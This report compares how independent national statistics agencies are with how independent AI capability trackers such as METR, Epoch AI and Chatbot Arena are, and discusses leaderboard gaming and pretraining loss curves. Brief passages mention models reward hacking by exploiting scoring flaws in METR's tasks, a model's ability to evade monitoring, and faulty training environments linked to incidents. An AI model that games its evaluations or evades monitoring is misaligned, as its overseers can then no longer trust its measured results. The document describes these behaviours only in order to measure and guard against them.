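### Greece: prosecution for the correction

Greece punished its chief statistician even though European law protected the independence of official statistics. In October 2009 a newly elected government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 percent of GDP. The previous government had told the EU that spring to expect 3.7 percent. The European Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek officials had deliberately misreported figures and that the statistical office had been vulnerable to political pressure. Greece then passed a law making the office, now called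 ELSTAT, independent of the finance ministry.

Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, took over ELSTAT, Greece's statistical agency, in August 2010. In November the agency put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat had expressed reservations about Greek figures several times before he arrived, but it accepted the new ones without any. Many Greeks disputed them, because lenders were demanding harsh budget cuts in return for loans. Former members of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the cuts, and prosecutors charged him with causing the state a loss of €171 billion. The Supreme Court repeatedly revived the case after judges recommended dropping it, and it did not end until 2019.

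In 2017 an appeal court convicted Georgiou on another charge and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. He had sent the 2009 figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The courts convicted him even though the European code of practice already made the head of the office solely responsible for such releases. In a separate civil case, a court held him liable for damaging a former colleague's reputation with statements that it accepted as true.

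Greece's figures were sound even while its statistician was on trial for them. The legal protection of his office safeguarded the figures, but he suffered personally for more than a decade. It is hard to measure how his ordeal may have affected his successors' willingness to publish unwelcome figures. The EU also responded by giving itself the power to fine euro-area countries that misreport debts and deficits, and in 2015 it fined Spain nearly €19 million because the Valencia region had concealed health spending.

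### The United States since August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, which was a large revision. Such revisions occur mainly because some employers answer the survey late. Hours later President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, about a year and a half into her four-year term, and accused her without evidence of manipulating the report. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, said commissioners do not see the numbers until staff have finished them and locked them in the computer system.

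Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, became acting commissioner after McEntarfer's dismissal. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the Bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. On the morning of 7 August 2026, the Bureau published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal, and the Senate confirmed Matsumoto that day by 51 votes to 47.

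The Bureau has reported bad news throughout, including job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, and Mutikani found no evidence of manipulated data. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the Bureau would announce it in advance. This evidence suggests that the dismissal harmed confidence more than accuracy. A professional staff, a fixed calendar and a documented method make it hard for any commissioner, including a loyalist, to manipulate the figures secretly. But those protections depend on enough experienced staff, and on rules that the administration can rewrite.

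The Bureau's workforce fell from 2,321 in 2024 to 1,846 in mid-2026, according to the *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). Every agency with available figures lost at least 14 percent of its staff, and the education statistics agency went from about 100 people to 12. On 1 July 2026 only 6 of the 13 main agencies had a permanent head. The Bureau also had to shrink the sample for its consumer price index and stop publishing about 350 producer price indices, according to Mutikani. During a 43-day government shutdown it could not collect the household survey, so October 2025 has no unemployment rate, the first such gap in the series. A release calendar did not prevent the gap, because the staff who would have met it had been sent home.

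In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted how two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, may protect the identity of the people and firms behind their data. They may merge categories or withhold figures, but they may no longer add small random errors, a technique that lets an agency publish detailed tables without exposing anyone. Pierson and colleagues argue that the order seems to undermine the trust regulation, which leaves such decisions to the statistical agency. The order is the regulation's first serious test, and it concerns statistical methods, where the regulation ought to be strongest.

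In August the department went further and removed language banning political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to Wang (2026), *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The change came after the Census Bureau issued a report with ties to a Trump-aligned think tank. The economist Wolfers (2026), in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, quotes one of the deleted lines: "Protection from inappropriate influence is a hallmark of scientific integrity." He concludes that the administration may now suppress an inconvenient finding. His conclusion is too strong for the main economic series, because Directive 3 still requires agencies to publish them on schedule and the trust regulation still applies. He may well be right about one-off studies that have no scheduled release date.

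The policy does not cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is part of the Labor Department, but the administration's 2027 budget request proposes moving the bureau to the Commerce Department.

Another worry is a new employment category, under which the White House made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss in June 2026. They include some OMB statisticians but so far hardly anyone at the statistical agencies themselves. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Reuters that people at those agencies produce numbers that affect policy but do not hold policy-influencing jobs, and that she feared the administration would not recognize the distinction.

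### Evidence that independence improves the numbers

Researchers cannot randomly assign independence to countries, so they have to look for signs of interference in the data. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments cannot edit. If all governments reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP under any political system. Martínez found that reported GDP rose more for the same increase in light in more authoritarian countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, real growth of 3 percent would be reported as about 4 percent.

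The study covers many countries over two decades, and Martínez tested other explanations, such as differences in what the economies produce. But he measured democracy, and democracies tend to have other things besides independent statisticians that could stop governments from falsifying the accounts, such as free newspapers, opposition parties and courts. Argentina was a democracy throughout the years when it published false inflation figures, so elections alone do not prevent falsification.

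There is less evidence on trust, and some of it points the other way. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, gave Argentines different inflation figures during the period of manipulation and asked what they expected prices to do. People adjusted the official figure upwards for the bias they believed it had, and then used it. A false series can therefore keep some of its value as long as people know roughly how biased it is. That is much harder to know when the bias is new or irregular, or when there is no private estimate to compare the series with.

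Distrust may also damage the data directly by making people less willing to answer surveys. Pierson and colleagues report that only 38 percent of the farmers in a US planting survey replied in March 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and that the chair of the board that issues the crop estimates blamed a growing gap in trust. But response to household surveys has been falling for decades in many rich countries, including some that have not dismissed any statisticians.

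### An independent office with a failing survey

The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gets its unemployment rate from the Labour Force Survey, a household survey much like the American one. The share of approached households that took part fell from nearly 48 percent in 2013 to about 17 percent in the third quarter of 2023. In October 2023 the ONS judged the results too unreliable to publish in the usual way and replaced them for a time with estimates based on tax and benefit records. It brought the survey back in February 2024 with a warning that the figures were still "in development".

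Low response does two kinds of damage. Fewer answers mean more random error: with the same number of households approached, a fall from 48 to 17 percent widens the margin of error by about two-thirds. The other problem is that the people who answer may differ from the people who don't:

bias = share who do not answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

Suppose the employment rate is 2 percentage points lower among people who answer the survey than among those who don't. With 48 percent answering, the survey understates employment by about 1 point, and with 17 percent answering, by about 1.7. Weighting the answers by age, sex and region corrects only the part of the difference that those traits explain. Approaching more households reduces the random error but not the bias. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated from tax records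 and other sources that the survey was missing about 930,000 workers. The Bank of England had to set interest rates without knowing whether the share of people in work was falling.

No minister had caused this. The American survey reached its own record low, 64 percent, in November 2025, three months after the president dismissed the commissioner. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the surveys contact people differently, but the gap is very large, and the much weaker survey is in the country where the law protects the statistics agency far more strongly.

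In 2025 the government and the Statistics Authority asked Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, to find out what had gone wrong at the ONS. His review, published that June, traced most of the well-known problems with its economic statistics to the office's own planning and decisions. Leaders had favoured new and ambitious projects and paid too little attention to the core surveys, and senior people were reluctant to hear bad news. These poor priorities lasted for several years, and the National Statistician had the legal freedom to set them without a minister's approval.

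Devereux proposed splitting the top job, so that an experienced manager would run the ONS while the National Statistician concentrated on statistics. He did not recommend giving ministers more say over the figures. The government agreed to the split and appointed a separate permanent secretary, the most senior rank in the civil service, to run the office.

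## How independent are the bodies that track AI now?

No statute protects the people who measure AI capability. Their independence depends on contracts, funding and habit, and it can differ between projects at the same organization. Governments that wanted more favorable official figures have changed the method, controlled what was published and when, looked at the numbers early, or removed the person responsible. So the useful questions about an AI tracker are who chooses its method, who decides what it publishes and when, who sees the results first, and who can end the work.

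### Testing models that anyone can use

Trackers have the most freedom when they test a model that is already on sale, because they need little from the developer beyond an account. Similarly, Alberto Cavallo needed nobody's permission to collect Argentine supermarket prices. METR chooses its own tasks and its own statistical method for estimating time horizons, and no developer can veto a result.

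METR's rule of publishing once a model is public and the estimate is sound is a real protection, because it doesn't depend on whether the result is favorable to anyone. But it leaves a lot to discretion. A measurement takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can come much later. In the spring of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models that had no time horizon. It cited limited capacity, and said that it gave priority to measurements used in assessing risk and sometimes measured a model out of curiosity. These reasons are believable, but a reader can't tell whether a model is missing because METR had no time for it or because its result was awkward. An agency under Directive 3 has to name its releases a year ahead, so a missing one is obvious.

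The rule also lets developers influence when results are published, because METR publishes nothing until they release the model, and an unreleased model never enters the series. This can change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace if only the public models are counted, but not once the unreleased models are included.

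Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks in its capability index and publishes the scores itself. It calls the index an independent product, but says that the index builds on research supported by Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. The calculation limits what a sponsor could gain, because a statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of all the AI models, so nobody sets the weights by hand. The staff still decide which benchmarks go in, and a developer would benefit if they favoured the ones its models do well on. When it launched the index, Epoch planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks, which would let them check whether the ranking depends on the choice.

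Artificial Analysis answers only to its owners. It sells subscriptions and does private benchmarking for AI companies, so some of the firms it ranks are its customers. Its founders have described a "mystery shopper" policy, under which staff buy access through accounts that a provider can't trace to them, so that the provider can't serve them a better version than other customers get. The policy works well against cheating by the companies under test, but it doesn't stop the owners from dropping an unpopular index or selling the business.

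### FrontierMath

Epoch AI had less control over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, and the best models at the time solved under 2 percent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the work.

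Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributors had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch was holding back another set of problems to check results independently, and it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

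The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders had to take these explanations largely on trust, because OpenAI had the answers to the problems when it announced its score.

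Epoch chose the method, and the problems were good, but it made the mistake of letting a company whose models it was testing decide when the public could learn of the company's role. If the biggest supermarket chain paid for the list of goods in the price index and kept a copy, its prices for those goods might still be honest. But economists would want to know about the arrangement before they used the index, and they would not accept a verbal promise.

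### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by ratings calculated from millions of visitors' votes. For each vote, a visitor types a question and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of these contests. The study found that a handful of large developers could privately test many unreleased variants on the site and choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4.

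Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if no model has improved. If all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be, on average, about 20 points above the true one. A developer that submits one model gets no such advantage. A government could bias its unemployment rate in the same way by commissioning 27 surveys and publishing only the lowest result.

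Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had together received about 30 percent. A developer can use this data to learn what voters like.

The site's operators replied that they had described private testing publicly for a year, and they disputed the size of the effect. Some of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The episode that drew the most attention did not depend on the study's estimates. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an "experimental" variant tuned for conversation. When the site added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

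The operators chose the method here, and visitors supplied the votes. But some developers saw results first and could withhold bad ones, so the independent method did little to make the scores independent. METR's rule would have prevented part of the problem because it covers any sound estimate of a released model, but it would not have revealed the other 26 variants.

### A government institute

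The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is publicly funded and has no products to sell, and its staff can handle classified material, which helps when the subject is hacking or weapons. Its scientists design the tests. But it answers to a minister, while the UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament.

The minister's power over the AI Safety Institute became visible in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A government is entitled to decide what its researchers work on, and nobody has accused Kyle of interfering with results. But if a minister removed a subject from a national statistician's programme by press release, the statistician could expect an argument in Parliament.

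The institute also decides how much to reveal. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models under colour names, so readers could not compare developers or follow one over time. It needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release, and the developer can use the findings to fix problems before launch. This is good for safety, but it lets an interested party see the results first. Either a minister or a company could also end this pre-release testing, which the public can't repeat.

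### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can learn little from a company's public models about how fast it is improving its unreleased ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

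Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published evidence came mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

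Under the terms of the assessment, METR had the final word on methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing information. The opening paragraph of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

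The same kind of right had done little harm earlier in the year. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in March, the company made five redactions, and METR (2026) judged that publishing the missing passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to public understanding. A company can easily be open when its secrets have little to do with the question under review. In November the question was how fast the company's research was going, and the best evidence was information a competitor would want.

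Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The defence is reasonable, and statistical agencies also keep firms' data secret. But the agencies publish totals that combine many firms, so readers lose little by not seeing each firm's data, whereas a study of one company has no other firms' data to combine.

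Anthropic also had some control over the work. It could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Because Anthropic could redact the report, it also had to read it before publication. METR acknowledged that criticizing the redactions might affect its future access to Anthropic or other companies.

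METR has criticized Anthropic in public anyway. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were low. It objected, among other things, to a small staff survey that Anthropic had treated as evidence. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

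METR could also compare the public and private versions of that risk report, which let it make a correction no outsider could have made. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

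### Does closeness help or hurt?

Anthropic has since made the arrangement more permanent. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outsiders who report their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company.

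*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and by its own account has close social ties to some of them. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is as good as money.

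Gyges is right about the lack of authority, and the dropped check on computing power is a small example of its effects. The charge that METR would be too friendly fits the record less well, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Money doesn't seem to be the source of pressure either. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR could survive the loss of free tokens. But it couldn't replace the access that companies give it, so a company that wanted to influence METR could stop inviting it.

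Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, proposed a different safeguard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that third-party investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. Outsiders can then also evaluate the evaluators, and a company gains less by hiring a lenient one. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, although METR's table of what was missing let readers see by how much.

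METR's access produced knowledge that nobody would otherwise have had, but readers have to trust METR. That tradeoff can be worthwhile for a one-off investigation, but it suits a series badly, because a series needs the same access every time and the company can refuse it in a quarter when the result would be embarrassing.

### Companies as their own statisticians

Companies also publish measurements of themselves with no outsider involved. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure counts lines and not their quality. In informal polls that METR saw, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The candour is welcome, but a company that chooses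 its own measure can also stop reporting it at any time.

Anthropic's in-house capability index borrows Epoch's method and adds the company's own tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and it overlaps so little with Epoch's data that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders can't recompute the index without the internal benchmarks.

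The most closely guarded number of all became public on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onwards. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. Loss is calculated after the first stage alone:

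loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum over all N tokens of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Perplexity, another common way to report the result, is e raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this result, because only OpenAI has the text and the raw models. Some of the change might come from the models getting better at predicting OpenAI's kind of code more than at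 predicting text in general.

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve ends with three models the company has not released. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

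Loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. For scale, Epoch scaled its own version of the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

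Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily cheat. It could stay within the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. This is Goodhart's law again, except that the company would be trying to get a bad score.

Third, a limit on pretraining would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports, from the same reply, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

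Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The case against relying on loss alone is convincing, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is hard to rebut. But the evidence for it comes from an index that only Anthropic can compute, and someone would have to compute the extra measures too. Both chief scientists are in much the same position as a finance minister who proposes a new definition of the deficit, because they know where their own unreleased models stand on each measure, and so which limits would slow them down and which would slow a competitor.

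Readers also can't put the two curves on one chart. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Some text is easier to predict, so the choice of data affects the loss. The choice of units does too. If one company's software splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,250, and both models give the whole passage the same probability, the second company will report a 20 percent lower loss per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. Removing the difference in data would require someone to run every company's raw models on the same text, with the companies' permission.

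## What would properly documented methods look like for an AI series?

Outsiders could do more with OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves if each company had published the text, units and calculation behind them. Statistical agencies have standard formats for describing their methods, so an economist in Chile can look up how Finland defines unemployment, how many people it surveys and how it corrects mistakes, without having to contact the Finnish agency.

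### The standards that agencies use

Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange (SDMX) is a format for sending statistics between organizations' computers. Seven international bodies, including the IMF, the World Bank and Eurostat, started it in 2001, when national offices had to send each of them much the same figures in different layouts. Under SDMX, each number comes with codes from shared lists for details such as its frequency, country, sex and age group. It also has attributes such as its unit and a status code, which can mark the value as provisional or flag a break in the series. Anyone who downloads the value 6.1 can see, for example, that it is the monthly unemployment rate of Portuguese women over 25, in percent, and that it may still change. SDMX does not improve the survey itself, so a number with correct codes can still come from a badly run survey.

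The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) came out of the social-science data archives of the 1990s and covers the survey in much finer detail. A DDI file gives the exact wording of each question, who had to answer it, the permitted answers, and how many respondents gave each one. Researchers need this to reanalyse individual answers. Someone studying job searches, for example, has to know that interviewers skip the job-search question for people who already have work.

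The Generic Statistical Business Process Model, which UNECE maintains, lists the steps of producing statistics in eight phases: specify needs, design, build, collect, process, analyse, disseminate and evaluate. Statistics offices use it to divide up work, compare costs and record where in production a problem arose. For example, the processing phase includes weighting the answers to match the population, and the analysis phase includes checking that no published table identifies a household.

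European offices describe each series for their readers in the Euro SDMX Metadata Structure (ESMS), a form that has the same headings whether the subject is fish catches or wages. Eurostat has since combined it with a more technical form for quality reports to create the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS). SIMS has 19 main headings, including unit of measure, confidentiality, release policy, accuracy, comparability and data revision. Some entries are numbers, such as the share of the sample that did not respond and the average size of past revisions. Because the headings are fixed, readers can see when an office has reported nothing about its errors.

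The IMF's standards cover what a country publishes and when. After Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95 surprised investors, partly because important figures came out late or not at all, the Fund created the Special Data Dissemination Standard in 1996. Subscribing is voluntary, but subscribers must publish certain series at a set frequency and within a set time. Consumer prices, for example, must come out every month, no more than a month after the period they cover. Subscribers must also publish a release calendar and descriptions of their methods, and the Fund monitors whether they comply. Countries with weaker statistical systems can use a less demanding version.

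An AI tracker could use any of these, but SIMS is the best place to start, because it is written for people who need to know how far to trust a number they want to use. METR's time horizon is a good series to try it on, because METR has explained its method in unusual detail.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, 228 in the current version, Time Horizon 1.1. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives examples. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one layout to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Where the automatic score is a number instead of a pass or a fail, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

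Next, METR finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original paper, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need 2, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of those times, about 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average is about 4.7.

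METR then tests the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, open files and keep working through many steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. Some attempts pass through what researchers call reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

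Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

Finally, METR fits the logistic curve that Nguyen and Fithian started from. The fitting software estimates the ability, α, and the steepness, β, that best match the model's passes and failures, and METR then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

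Suppose the estimated horizon is two hours and the estimated β is 0.6. The model's predicted chance of success is then 80 percent on a 24-minute task, 50 percent on a two-hour task and 23 percent on an eight-hour task. The 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, which is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

A 50 percent chance of success at two hours is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

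METR also calculates a margin of error. It randomly draws task families, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the published interval. In the release notes for Time Horizon 1.1, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. With an interval that wide, a 10 percent difference between two models means little.

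### A European-style sheet for Time Horizon 1.1

METR published these explanations across a paper, a web page, release notes and a public data file. The summary below groups them under headings adapted from SIMS.

| Field | What METR has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The task length, in human expert time, at which a model has a predicted 50 percent chance of success | Answered |
| Population of tasks | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but no definition of the wider body of work that the tasks represent | Blank |
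| Population of models | Public frontier models, as capacity allows, but no list of the models that the series ought to cover | In part |
| Sample | 228 tasks, their sources and their lengths, but no rule for choosing them | In part |
| Unit | Minutes or hours of work by a skilled person who is new to the project | Answered |
| Collection | Who the human testers are, what they are told, how many attempts each model gets, how reviewers deal with reward hacking | Answered |
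| Accuracy | A 95 percent interval for each estimate and a warning about horizons above 16 hours, but measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more | In part |
| Comparability | Old and new estimates side by side, but 19 of the first 33 models have only an old one | In part |
| Release policy | Publication once a model is public and the estimate is sound, but no dates | In part |
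| Revision policy | A dated log of changes, but no statement of when or why METR will revise | Blank |
| Confidentiality | Some tasks are private and companies hosting open models must not store them, but there is no policy on what stays secret or for how long | In part |

The answered fields are better than many official ones. The unit field is a good example, because "human expert" could mean very different people. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR states clearly that its horizons refer to people without that background, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Without this information, a manager might wrongly expect a model with a two-hour horizon to do what her senior engineer does in two hours.

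METR has also published notes by one of the paper's main authors on how much the smaller choices matter. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25 percent. Failed human attempts are harder to handle, and METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task may take longer, and counting it would raise the estimated task lengths and so the horizons. With these notes, a user who prefers another convention at least knows roughly what difference it would make.

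The most serious gap is that METR describes the kinds of tasks in its suite but not the larger body of work they represent. The American unemployment survey, by contrast, is meant to represent every civilian of working age outside institutions such as prisons. METR noticed the problem when it enlarged the suite for version 1.1 and the trend changed slightly. The new tasks probably had a somewhat different mix of difficulty from the old ones, which METR attributed to the lack of a strict selection rule. It concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

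This gap weakens the accuracy field too. Resampling the 228 tasks gives a proper margin of error if they are a random sample from a larger set. Experts chose these tasks by judgement, so the interval describes how much the result would vary with other tasks chosen similarly, but it can't account for bias in the choice. The notes on METR's site acknowledge that the choice may be biased, because METR, like most makers of AI benchmarks, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

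Random sampling of software work would be ideal, but there is no register of software tasks to draw from, and each task takes a lot of work to turn into a fair test. Price statisticians in many countries use an easier method. They choose individual products by judgement, but within categories whose weights come from a survey of household spending. METR could similarly publish quotas, such as the share of debugging, security and machine-learning tasks in each range of lengths, and keep to them whenever it replaces a task. The quotas would still be a judgement, but everyone could see them and METR could not change them by accident.

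The human times for long tasks are the other weak point. METR measured only 5 of the 31 times in the top range, and the rest are estimates. Ordinary noise in these estimates has little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. But according to the notes, Tom Cunningham of METR warned that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The published interval does not include this kind of error.

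Measuring the missing times would be expensive but feasible. Four eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take 832 hours of skilled work, about a third of what METR collected for the whole original paper. The real total would be higher, because some of the tasks are longer than eight hours and only about half of the human attempts at the harder tasks in that paper succeeded. Until it has those times, METR could mark each affected horizon. Eurostat puts the letter "u", for low reliability, beside any number based on too little data, and the letter stays with the number when someone copies the table. METR warns readers about horizons above 16 hours on its web page, but journalists often copy a number without the notes around it.

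The revision field would be quick to fill in. METR already keeps a log of new models and corrections, which would satisfy the separate European heading for revision practice. A revision policy would tell users in advance what changes to expect.

### Documentation standards for AI results

Since 2025, several groups have written documentation standards for AI evaluations. Most cover a single test result, whereas a SIMS sheet covers a series.

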